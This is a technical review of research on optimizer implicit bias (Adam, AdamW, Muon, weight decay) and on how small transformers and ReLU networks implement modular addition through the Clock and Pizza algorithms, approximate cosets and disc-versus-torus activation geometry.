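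The theorem also determines the shape of the first-layer pre-activations. If both input phases were equal in every neuron, the pre-activations at each frequency would form a disc. Multiplying out the square shows that the score of c would then contain a wave in 2a − c. This wave would have the same phase in every neuron, so the neurons could not cancel it, and it would raise the score of the wrong answer c = 2a. At the maximum margin, however, all wrong answers tie. The input phases must therefore vary between neurons so that this term and similar ones cancel, which spreads the pre-activations over all four dimensions of the torus. An architecture that sums two shared embeddings before the hidden layer forces the input phases to be equal, so at any one frequency its simple neurons can only form a disc.

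An earlier theorem about training with a small penalty on the norm of the weights shows that the margin of the best solution approaches the maximum as the penalty approaches zero. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent finds this solution. But when Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on the full table for p = 71, penalizing the same norm as in the theorem, the network approached the predicted margin and almost every neuron had a single frequency.

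### Adam and the largest entry

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam, when training a linear classifier on separable data, converges to the maximum margin relative to the largest absolute entry of β. Gradient descent maximizes a different margin. The proof assumes that every step uses all the training examples, that the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, and that Adam's average of the gradient reduces the weight of past values at least as fast as its average of the squared gradient does.

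In the example with x = (4, 1, −2, 1), the gradient always points along −x. Gradient descent therefore moves β along (4, 1, −2, 1), while Adam, which evens out step sizes across coordinates, moves it along (1, 1, −1, 1).

This measure depends on the coordinate axes, but it does not favour weight vectors that lie along them. A unit vector in d dimensions has a largest entry of 1 if it lies along an axis and 1/√d if its entries are equal, so the theorem predicts evenly spread weights in this setting. The theorem does not by itself explain why a transformer's activations would line up with coordinates.

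In practice, Adam adds a small constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, to the denominator. Zhang and colleagues left it out, and earlier work had shown that with ε the eventual limit is the L2 solution. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciled the two results. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam's steps become proportional to them, as in gradient descent. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, this happens after a number of steps of order (ln 1/ε)², which is about 340 for ε = 10⁻⁸, up to an unknown constant factor. At that point the classifier still nearly maximizes the largest-entry margin. It gets close to the L2 solution only after a further number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, so a run of ordinary length may end before then.

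Batch size can change which solution Adam favours. Baek, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that Adam with one training example per step converges to the L2 solution on datasets in which all coordinates of an example have the same magnitude, such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2). Adam's running averages of squared gradients are then the same for every coordinate, so it scales all coordinates equally. Full-batch Adam converges to the largest-entry solution on the same data. Signum, which uses only the sign of each entry of the averaged gradient, keeps the largest-entry preference at every batch size if its averaging is slow enough.

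*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin results beyond linear models to a class of smooth networks. For Muon, the corresponding measure is the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. However, *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) describes how Muon's bias can shift from this norm to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Neither norm changes under rotation, so neither biases Muon toward particular axes.

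An experiment by Singh suggests that this distinction affects the function a network learns as well as its coordinates. The task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it, by fitting a product UVᵀ. Gradient descent, Muon and two other rules that respect rotations of the inner space recovered the matrix better than all five coordinate-wise rules, including Adam. Adam's relative error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five learning rates. As Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate step sizes with one shared step size, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.201. However, signum, a coordinate-wise rule, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size decreased slowly enough, so respecting rotations was not strictly necessary.

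### Weight decay and the choice of axes

Ordinary weight decay corresponds to an L2 penalty. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the maps around it to compensate changes neither the network's function nor the sum of squared weights, so weight decay does not favour one orientation of a circle over another if nothing else distinguishes them.

With a ReLU, weight decay can favour particular directions even though the penalty itself treats all directions alike. Suppose a hidden layer must pass on two non-negative numbers, x₁ and x₂. If each neuron carries one number, two neurons suffice, with input and output weights of 1 and a total squared weight of 4. Rotating the neurons' directions by 45° makes one carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The ReLU sets the second value to zero whenever x₁ is larger, so the layer needs a third neuron for (x₁ − x₂)/√2. This raises the total squared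 weight to 6, so weight decay favours the axis-aligned solution.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a similar effect in a ReLU encoder whose neurons should each match one hidden variable behind the data. Without weight decay, only 3 of 10 runs reached a correlation of 0.90 between neurons and variables within a million updates. Among the runs that reached it, the median time fell from 640,000 updates without decay to 133,500 with weight decay of 0.03.

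Adam can also break the rotation symmetry, and then the form of the decay matters. One can add the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which adds λw to the gradient. Alternatively, one can leave the loss alone and shrink the weights directly at each step, which is decoupled weight decay. For gradient descent the two are identical, because

w − η(∇L + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L.

With Adam, adding a weight penalty to the loss has a different effect from decoupled weight decay. Adam divides each weight's gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by that gradient's typical size. If two equal weights have typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, the penalty pulls the second toward zero about a hundred times as strongly, as long as the penalty contributes little to those gradients. Decoupled decay, which turns Adam into AdamW, shrinks both weights by the same fraction.

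*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) shows that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for minimizing the loss with every weight at most 1/λ in absolute value. The result requires a continuously differentiable loss, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU networks. It also requires a step-size condition similar to that of Zhang and colleagues, and the gradient average must again discount past values at least as fast as the average of squared gradients.

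Adam moves a weight by at most about η per step on average, and weight decay shrinks it by ηλ times its size. The two balance when the weight's magnitude reaches 1/λ, which is 10 for λ = 0.1. This bound on each weight makes the permitted region a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. Xie and Li proved a more general version for optimizers that take the steepest step of fixed size under a chosen norm. The norm determines the shape of the region, which still scales with 1/λ. With the L2 norm, the same decay confines the weights to a ball, which has no preferred axes.

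Experiments tested the bound on a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text. With λ = 1 and λ = 2, the largest weight stayed within the predicted limits of 1 and 0.5 for three settings of Adam's averaging constants. It exceeded these limits with the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, because the average of squared gradients then changes too slowly for the chosen step size and decay. The cube therefore reliably describes some AdamW runs but not all.

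### Rotating the data can reverse Adam's advantage

Since Adam depends on the axes, its solution can depend on how the data lie relative to them. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) examines a two-dimensional classification task. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. The best possible boundary between the classes is bent. An earlier study found that a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary with gradient descent and a bent one, closer to the best possible, with Adam.

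DePavia and colleagues then rotated the data. Gradient descent is rotation-equivariant, so its straight boundary rotated with the data. After a rotation of π/32, or about 5.6°, Adam also produced a straight boundary, but it classified worse than the one from gradient descent. They proved a corresponding result for sign gradient descent, a version of Adam without memory. For every rotation angle that is not a multiple of 90°, there are cluster positions and noise levels for which all neurons end up pointing along the same diagonal, so the boundary is x₁ = −x₂ regardless of the angle. The clusters used in the π/32 experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions, but the experiments still gave the predicted boundary, even when the network had bias terms and a trainable output layer.

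The data symmetry helps to explain the reversal. Before the rotation, reflecting the second coordinate leaves the distribution unchanged. Flipping the sign of a coordinate's gradients also flips the sign of Adam's update, so two neurons that start as mirror images with equal output weights remain mirror images and can form the two arms of a bent boundary. The rotation keeps the distribution's shape but tilts its line of symmetry relative to the axes, and Adam's updates do not preserve reflection about the tilted line. In the theorem's setting, both coordinates of a neuron's gradient then have the same sign at every step, so sign gradient descent always moves the neuron along the diagonal.

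The proposed remedy chooses the axes from the problem itself. It averages the outer product of the loss gradient with itself over randomly sampled weights, and uses the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as new coordinates for the weights. When the data rotate, these eigenvectors rotate with them, so Adam performs the same calculation at every angle. DePavia and colleagues proved this invariance for any deterministic algorithm that uses only gradients, provided the distribution of the sampled weights has no preferred direction.

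Under this guarantee, the boundary turns with the data, but it may not be bent. In the experiments, Adam recovered the bent boundary only with both the new coordinates and a much larger ε than usual (3.0 instead of 10⁻⁸). The larger ε alone gave an almost straight boundary, even on unrotated data.

### Why some trained networks use only a few frequencies

The theorem for modular addition predicts that a network uses every frequency, but the network that Zhong and colleagues examined for p = 59 had only three main circles. The switch from squaring neurons to ReLU does not explain this. Morwani and colleagues also trained a one-layer ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty for p = 71, and its neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies, although a typical neuron had about 90% of its Fourier power at one frequency instead of nearly 100%.

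The more likely causes are parts of the network that the theorem leaves out, such as the trainable embedding and the second hidden layer. Each of these reduced the number of frequencies in McCracken and colleagues' experiments. In most experiments, the network also trains on only part of the table and for a finite time, whereas the theorem describes the best solution on the full table as the penalty approaches zero.

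Using few frequencies reduces the margin. If the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 contribute equally, the correct answer scores 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 1.94. The gap is 0.35 per frequency, compared with 1.02 for all 29 frequencies and 0.006 for one. A shared embedding could compensate for this loss. Once the embedding contains a circle for a frequency, every neuron can use it without additional embedding weights, so a network that needs fewer circles needs less weight in the embedding. None of the theorems above includes this effect, and none implies that a network with p = 59 should learn three frequencies.

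## Controlled experiments: modular addition with constant and with learned attention

None of the theorems on implicit bias covers attention, but Zhong and colleagues studied its effect by experiment. They trained transformers on the same modular addition table and varied how strongly attention could depend on the inputs. They attributed the outputs to the Pizza algorithm when attention was constant and to the Clock algorithm when it was learned.

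### The Clock: adding angles by multiplying coordinates

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, identified the Clock algorithm from the weights of a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo p = 113. The algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. On a clock face, where p = 12, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

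A network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the trigonometric identities

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b,

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b.

The coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c). For 10 + 3, the correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7 gets −1. The correct answer scores 1 whichever two numbers the network adds.

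Both identities multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, and attention can supply such products. Suppose an attention head gives weight A to the first number and 1 − A to the second, and reads the vectors V(a) and V(b) from them. Its output is

A·V(a) + (1 − A)·V(b) = ½(V(a) + V(b)) + (A − ½)(V(a) − V(b)).

In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined, A − ½ was close to a multiple of cos θ_a − cos θ_b, apart from a phase shift. If V(a) contains cos θ_a, the last term then contains (cos θ_a − cos θ_b)², whose expansion includes the product cos θ_a cos θ_b. With attention fixed at A = ½, the last term is zero, leaving only the average of the two vectors.

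The evidence that the outputs follow the Clock formula is strong. The network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five Clock scores explained 95% of the variance in its outputs. Removing any one of these frequencies from the outputs raised the error sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

The evidence that attention does the multiplying is weaker. Only two of the four heads multiplied, each at a single frequency. The other two had nearly opposite attention patterns, so their product terms cancelled and they merely amplified the embeddings. The products for the remaining three frequencies therefore had to come from the ReLU layer after attention.

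### The Pizza: doubling the angle of a midpoint

The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two embeddings. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15° and a distance of 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30°, the position of 1. In general the midpoint is

½(E_a + E_b) = cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction is half the sum of the angles, up to a half-turn, and its length is |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|. In the example, half the sum is 195° and half the difference is 105°. Since cos 105° is negative (about −0.26), the midpoint lies at 15° instead of 195°. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because 2 × 15° = 30° and 2 × 195° = 390° are the same direction.

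The name comes from the shape of the regions. All midpoints with the same correct answer lie on one line through the centre, and the points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc.

The score of a candidate c is the Clock score multiplied by the length of the midpoint:

|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c).

The correct answer, 1, scores only 0.26 for 10 + 3 but 0.97 for 0 + 1. Unlike the Clock's outputs, the Pizza's depend on the difference between the inputs.

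The algorithm fails for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. Half the difference between their angles is 90°, whose cosine is zero, so every candidate scores zero.

For p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the most nearly opposite pairs have a midpoint only 0.03 from the centre. Using several circles helps because each frequency makes different pairs nearly opposite. For example, numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite on a circle of frequency 3, but on a circle of frequency 17 their midpoint is 0.93 from the centre.

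Doubling an angle does not require multiplication. The exact identity is cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t, and replacing the squares with absolute values changes the result by at most 0.17:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a midpoint (x, y), a network can therefore use eight neurons to approximate the two coordinates of the doubled direction as |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 10 + 3, these expressions give 0.18 and 0.09, a direction of about 27°, which is still closest to 1 on the clock face.

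Zhong and colleagues also proved that the factor cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) appears in every linear combination of the two circular embeddings that treats a and b alike. They therefore identified the Pizza by its output pattern instead of by a particular arrangement of neurons.

### Varying the attention rate

The experiment interpolated between constant and learned attention. For an attention rate α between 0 and 1, Zhong and colleagues replaced the matrix of attention weights M in each head with αM + (1 − α)J, where every entry of J is 1. A rate of 1 gives ordinary attention and a rate of 0 gives constant attention. Applied to the head described above, this changes the output to

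(1 − α/2)(V(a) + V(b)) + α(A − ½)(V(a) − V(b)),

so the attention rate directly scales the term that contains the products.

Zhong and colleagues trained the networks to add modulo 59 on a random 80% of the addition table. They used AdamW on all training examples at once for 20,000 steps, with a weight decay of 2. The standard network had one layer, a residual stream of width 128, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. The researchers chose each run's attention rate at random between 0 and 1. In a second set of runs, they also chose the width at random between 32 and 512, and in a third they used two to four layers. They discarded runs that did not reach full accuracy on the held-out sums.

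They classified the remaining networks with two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score of a candidate answer responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. It is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. In an exact Pizza, the score depends only on E_a + E_b, so the two gradients are identical. In an exact Clock with one circle, their similarity is cos(θ_a − θ_b), which is −0.87 for 10 + 3 and averages zero over all pairs of a and b.

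Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the score depends only on the difference. It is undefined for an exact Clock, because the correct answer's score is the same for every pair.

| Measure | Exact Pizza | Trained network, constant attention | Trained network, learned attention | Exact Clock |
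|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | undefined |

The constant-attention network is close to an exact Pizza on both measures. The learned-attention network is harder to classify. Its gradient symmetricity is well above zero, so it does not match an exact Clock. Its distance irrelevance shows that the correct score varies with something other than the difference between a and b. After reducing the network to a single circle, Zhong and colleagues found that the score varied with a + b and suggested the final step of the Clock was imperfect.

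### Isolating one circle at a time

When a network combines several circles, it can be hard to tell from its outputs what each circle contributes. Zhong and colleagues therefore kept only one circle by projecting the trained embeddings onto two principal components and leaving all other weights unchanged, a method they call circle isolation.

With one circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of the sums correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. The learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

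For each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in all the output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The two formulas share the factor cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the network were an exact Pizza, and the evidence for the Pizza is its near-perfect fit.

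Keeping the first six principal components, which is enough for three circles, gave 100% accuracy with learned attention and 91.4% with constant attention. The paper also reports 99.7% for the three main circles of the constant-attention network, without explaining why this differs from the 91.4%.

The remaining errors involve the companion circles, which have twice the frequency of the main ones. On a clock face, a companion of frequency 2 moves 60° per number, so 1 and 7 both lie at 60° and their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. The opposite direction, 240°, is the position of the correct answer, 8, on the main circle. For 2 and 8, the midpoint lies at 120°, and the opposite direction is 300°, the position of 10. The network can find the answer by reversing the midpoint, which is a linear operation, so it needs no ReLU.

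The companion adds −cos(θ_a − θ_b) · cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c) to the score of c. This raises the correct answer's score when a and b are opposite, where the main circle fails, and lowers it when a and b are equal, where the main circle works best. Zhong and colleagues isolated the companions and found that this formula explained more than 97% of the variance.

Companions seem to matter most early in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 steps, removing one companion lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the fully trained network, the three companions together contributed only the last 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that companions form to correct the main circles' errors and that weight decay later shrinks them.

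### A boundary that moves with width

At width 128, both measures shifted from Pizza-like to Clock-like values as the attention rate rose. When the width also varied, the boundary between the two regions was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to cross it.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the boundary to the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. A high attention rate makes products easy to compute, which favours the Clock. Widening the network strengthens the linear layers more than attention, because the linear layers' outputs become longer vectors while each attention weight remains a single number. This makes the Pizza more likely, since it relies on the linear layers and the ReLU.

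The same reasoning implies that a very wide network might learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention. After several tries, training at width 1,024 with an attention rate of 1 produced such a network, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Learned attention therefore allows Clock-like behaviour but does not guarantee it.

This success supports the explanation but does not isolate the cause, because widening these networks lengthens the embeddings, enlarges the attention heads and adds ReLU neurons all at once. Changing only the number of ReLU neurons would show whether that layer's capacity moves the boundary.

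Some networks fell between the two patterns, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that they may use the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied may be an example, since its attention supplied products at only two of its five frequencies. In one run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded.

Zhong and colleagues still found the main result, both patterns and the boundary, when they replaced ReLU with GELU (a smoother activation function), gave the two numbers separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

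### Most runs had no circular embeddings

The phase boundary describes only networks with circular embeddings. The criterion was met by 34% of the successful one-layer runs, and by 10%, 12% and 6% of networks with two, three and four layers. The other networks solved the task equally well with embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for future work. The symmetry of the table therefore does not guarantee circular embeddings under these training conditions.

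The criterion was strict, however. It measured how much of each of the first four principal components came from a single frequency, and required an average of at least 99.5%. Principal components can mix two circles that are equally strong, and a component that mixes two frequencies equally would score only 50%, even if the embeddings consisted of perfect circles. The true proportion of networks that use circles may therefore be higher than 34%.

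Filtering the runs also makes attention rates harder to compare. Non-circular embeddings appeared at low attention rates as well as in deeper networks, so the filter may have removed different proportions of runs at different rates. When Zhong and colleagues plotted all the successful one-layer runs, the pattern became noisier.

### How a ReLU layer doubles an angle

Eight neurons are enough to approximate the Pizza algorithm for one circle, but trained networks use more. In a network without attention, Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of 44 neurons associated with a single circle. Together, these neurons closely approximated a cosine of the doubled angle, although no simple rule described how much each one contributed.

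In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a rule linking neurons' input and output phases in one-layer transformers with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 ReLU neurons. Most neurons in their main example responded almost entirely to a single frequency. A neuron with input phase φ computed ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where s is half the sum of the two angles. It then multiplied the result by a wave over the candidate answers, cos(θ_c + 2φ), whose phase was twice the input phase. The same relation helps a frequency win the lottery that He and colleagues described.

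If the phases are spread around the whole circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(θ_c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c).

Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve. The integral doubles the angle because applying a ReLU to a cosine wave adds a component with twice the original frequency and an amplitude of 2/(3π), or about 0.21. Because the output phases are doubled, only this component contributes to the integral, and the others average to zero.

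In the main example, which used four frequencies, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size. Yip and colleagues also derived error bounds of 48% to 70% directly from the weights, without running the network on every input. These bounds are loose, but any bound below 100% means that the integral predicts the layer's output better than zero does.

The account fits most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained. In 100 of 151 runs with different initial weights and training splits, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. They examined 358 circles in these 100 networks, and for 82% of the circles all the measured errors were below 10%. The main frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values, as expected from the relabelling argument when every run draws a new training split.

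The main example had constant attention, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance across all its output scores and the Pizza formula only 86%, which seemed to contradict the Pizza account. Yip and colleagues resolved this by splitting the ReLU into two parts, ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2. For the outputs from the absolute-value part, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 85%. The linear part carried the contribution of the companion frequencies, which makes the correct score depend less on a − b.

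By the formulas above, a companion with 0.42 times the strength of the main circle would raise the share of variance explained by the Clock formula from 81% to 99%. The correct score would then vary between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of between 0 and 1. A network can therefore double the angles of midpoints, as in the Pizza, and still produce outputs that look like a Clock's.

This does not conflict with the fits that Zhong and colleagues obtained, because isolating a main circle removes its companion. The unmodified networks may also have differed. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, compared with 2 in the earlier experiment. If weight decay shrinks the companions, as Zhong and colleagues conjectured, the companions should be stronger in the later networks. But the two setups also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

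### Architecture as a cause

The experiment gives good evidence that architecture affects what a network learns from the same data. The attention rate was random, and in the runs with a fixed width of 128, the task, the optimizer and the rest of the architecture stayed the same. The shift in the two measures across these runs is therefore an effect of the attention rate. The filter for circular embeddings weakens this inference somewhat, because the attention rate may affect which runs pass the filter.

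It is less clear which property of the architecture matters. Constant attention removes the products, but it also makes the two embeddings reach the ReLU layer almost entirely as a sum. (The residual stream adds the second number's embedding once more, so the inputs are not perfectly interchangeable.) Another experiment, without attention, suggests that the summing itself matters. Zhong and colleagues compared ReLU networks that added the two embeddings with a network that concatenated them, which let the first layer give each number its own weights.

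The network that concatenated the embeddings generally had very high distance irrelevance, although it had no attention to perform multiplication. It was also more likely to learn non-circular embeddings than the corresponding network that added them. Giving the two numbers separate embeddings but still adding them made little difference. Adding the two vectors before the ReLU layer therefore has a large effect, and Clock-like distance irrelevance does not show that attention multiplied anything.

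Gradient symmetricity depends on how the output scores respond to the embeddings, and distance irrelevance depends only on the scores of correct answers, so neither measure describes the shape of the hidden activations. Networks with the same hidden shape can differ on both measures if later layers use that shape differently or if a few neurons deviate from the common pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found nearly the same disc in the first-layer pre-activations of the constant-attention and learned-attention networks that Zhong and colleagues published.

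## The same networks measured again: one family of shapes instead of two algorithms

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar data develop similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture or initial weights. People who reverse-engineer neural networks hope it is true, because what they learn about one network would then carry over to others. The Clock and the Pizza became a well-known counterexample because networks trained on the same table of sums seemed to learn two algorithms with little in common. Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers dispute this counterexample. McCracken and colleagues argue that both kinds of network follow one general template. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that both implement the same algorithm with equivalent geometry.

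### Simple neurons and approximate cosets

The first paper starts from single neurons. A simple neuron of frequency k has the pre-activation

cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R),

where θ_a = 2πka/p as before, and φ_L and φ_R are the neuron's phases for the first and second number. Its output weights form a cosine of the same frequency, which peaks at the sum of the neuron's two preferred inputs. A neuron that responds most strongly to a = 10 and b = 20 therefore gives most support to the answer 30.

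The neuron also supports other answers. Take p = 59 and k = 15. Since 15 × 4 = 60, one more than 59, adding 4 to a moves it only 1/59 of a turn around the circle. The neuron therefore responds almost as strongly to 6 and 14 as to 10, and gives 26 and 34 almost as much support as 30. McCracken and colleagues found this spacing of 4 in the constant-attention network published by Zhong and colleagues. They call the numbers within a few such steps of a centre an approximate coset. An exact coset appears when the frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With p = 66 and k = 11, for example, the numbers 0, 6, 12 and so on all land on the same point, so a neuron of that frequency responds to them identically.

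The Chinese Remainder Theorem uses exact cosets to split one calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder restricts the answer to one coset, and the two cosets share only that number. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the paper proposes an approximate version in which each frequency narrows the answer to a band of nearby candidates and the network adds up the evidence from all frequencies.

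The network published with constant attention had main frequencies 17, 3 and 15 (also written as 44). On these three circles, the wrong answers closest to the correct one differ from it by 7, 20 and 4, respectively. If each circle contributes a cosine of equal strength, a candidate that differs by 4 scores 0.99 on the frequency-15 circle, but only 0.57 on the frequency-17 circle and 0.29 on the frequency-3 circle. Its total is 1.86, compared with 3 for the correct answer.

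### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues estimated how many circles a network needs if it picks their frequencies at random. A wrong answer can rival the correct one only if it lies close to it on nearly every circle. Each added frequency multiplies the probability of such a coincidence by roughly a constant factor below one. There are about p/2 wrong answers to rule out, since candidates equally far above and below the correct answer tie. The required number of frequencies m therefore grows with the logarithm of p. For the correct answer to lead every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, the condition is

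m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.16, this simplifies to m > ln p, which is about 4.1 for p = 59. The derivation approximates each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, so the formula is better read as an estimate than a strict bound.

The group trained transformers with moduli up to 4,013 and fully connected networks with moduli up to 4,999, and logarithmic curves closely fit the number of frequencies, as predicted. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports that the constants in this scaling law are nearly the same for constant and learned attention. The estimate shows that a few frequencies are enough for a reasonable lead, but it doesn't show that training should stop at a few. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why a trainable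 embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number from p/2 to the order of ln p.

Their counts also give evidence about which frequencies occur together, a question the relabelling argument left open. In 100,000 fully connected networks trained with modulus 91, a network that had learned frequency 2 was less likely to have also learned 1 or 4. The paper suggests this is because circles whose frequencies are related by doubling tend to favour the same wrong answers.

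Support for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is mixed. In the same 100,000 networks, every frequency occurred about equally often. Symmetry guarantees this for a prime modulus but not for 91, because no relabelling turns frequency 7, which shares a factor with 91, into frequency 1. The networks could therefore have preferred the exact cosets of 7 and 13, but they did not. With modulus 66, however, all the architectures preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, and fully connected networks needed fewer neurons for frequencies 22 and 33. The paper counts the preference at 66 as strong evidence for its account, and takes the lack of one at 91 to mean that networks treat exact and approximate cosets alike. Since the account accommodates both results, it doesn't predict whether networks will prefer exact cosets.

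### How far the simple-neuron model holds

The evidence is much stronger for the claim that first-layer neurons are simple. McCracken and colleagues trained fully connected networks and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate (ten values from 0.00001 to 0.0025) and weight decay (10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³), using the same grid for constant and learned attention. They then replaced the neurons with fitted sine curves and checked whether each network still answered every sum correctly. A combination passed only if all ten networks did. A large part of the grid passed, and the first-layer fits were very close at every depth.

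The architectures differ in their deeper layers. In fully connected networks, a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b is enough to describe neurons in every layer. In transformers, neurons after the first layer can also carry a wave in a + b, the form the output requires, or a mixture of the two forms.

Some first-layer neurons also deviate from the model. In narrow networks, many have a weak second frequency, which fades as the width grows from 512 to 16,384 neurons. In about a quarter of the runs with modulus 91, a few neurons combined several multiples of one frequency. Removing such a cluster of neurons hardly affected accuracy.

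The same paper offers an explanation for the non-circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues set aside. Many may be circles plotted in mismatched pairs of principal components. For example, one network with modulus 91 had circles of frequency 35, 8 and 25. Its first two components both had frequency 35, so plotting them together gave a circle. The third had frequency 8, so plotting it against the first gave a complicated looping curve. But the filter that excluded such runs scored each component separately, and a network whose components each had a single frequency would have passed it. This explanation therefore cannot account for all the excluded runs.

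McCracken and colleagues treat the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a template that different mechanisms can implement, as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. They allow that Pizza and Clock circuits may compute the features in very different ways, but the later paper disputes this.

### Why the phases decide between a disc and a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider all the neurons of one frequency together. For p = 59, their pre-activations form a table with 3,481 rows, one for each pair (a, b), and one column for each neuron. Each row is a point, and the rank of the table is the number of dimensions these points span.

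Suppose every neuron has equal phases for the two inputs, φ_L = φ_R = φ. The angle-sum identity turns its pre-activation into

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ.

The two sums in brackets are the same for every neuron, and only the phase varies. Each neuron is therefore a linear combination of those two sums, so the table has rank 2 and the points form the disc.

If the two phases vary independently, the expansion has four terms:

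cos θ_a cos φ_L − sin θ_a sin φ_L + cos θ_b cos φ_R − sin θ_b sin φ_R.

The terms for a and b need not appear together, so with at least four neurons the table generally has rank 4 and the points form the torus.

The disc is a linear projection of the torus, formed by adding the first and third torus coordinates, and the second and fourth. For p = 59, the projection merges each pair (a, b) only with its swapped version (b, a), because the sum of two points on a circle determines both points, but not their order, unless they are opposite each other. The torus therefore has 3,481 distinct points and the disc has 1,770. Losing the order of the inputs doesn't affect the answer, but the projection also crowds nearly opposite pairs together around the disc's centre.

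Between equal and independent phases there is a continuum. Let ψ be the average of a neuron's two phases and η half their difference. The pre-activation then equals

cos η · [cos(θ_a + ψ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)] − sin η · [sin(θ_a + ψ) − sin(θ_b + ψ)].

The first bracket lies in the two dimensions of the disc and the second in the two dimensions that the projection removes. Over all pairs, the disc contains a fraction cos² η of the neuron's variance. If the phases differ by 10°, this fraction is 99.2%. If the phases are independent and uniform, the average fraction is one half, and the variance spreads evenly over all four dimensions.

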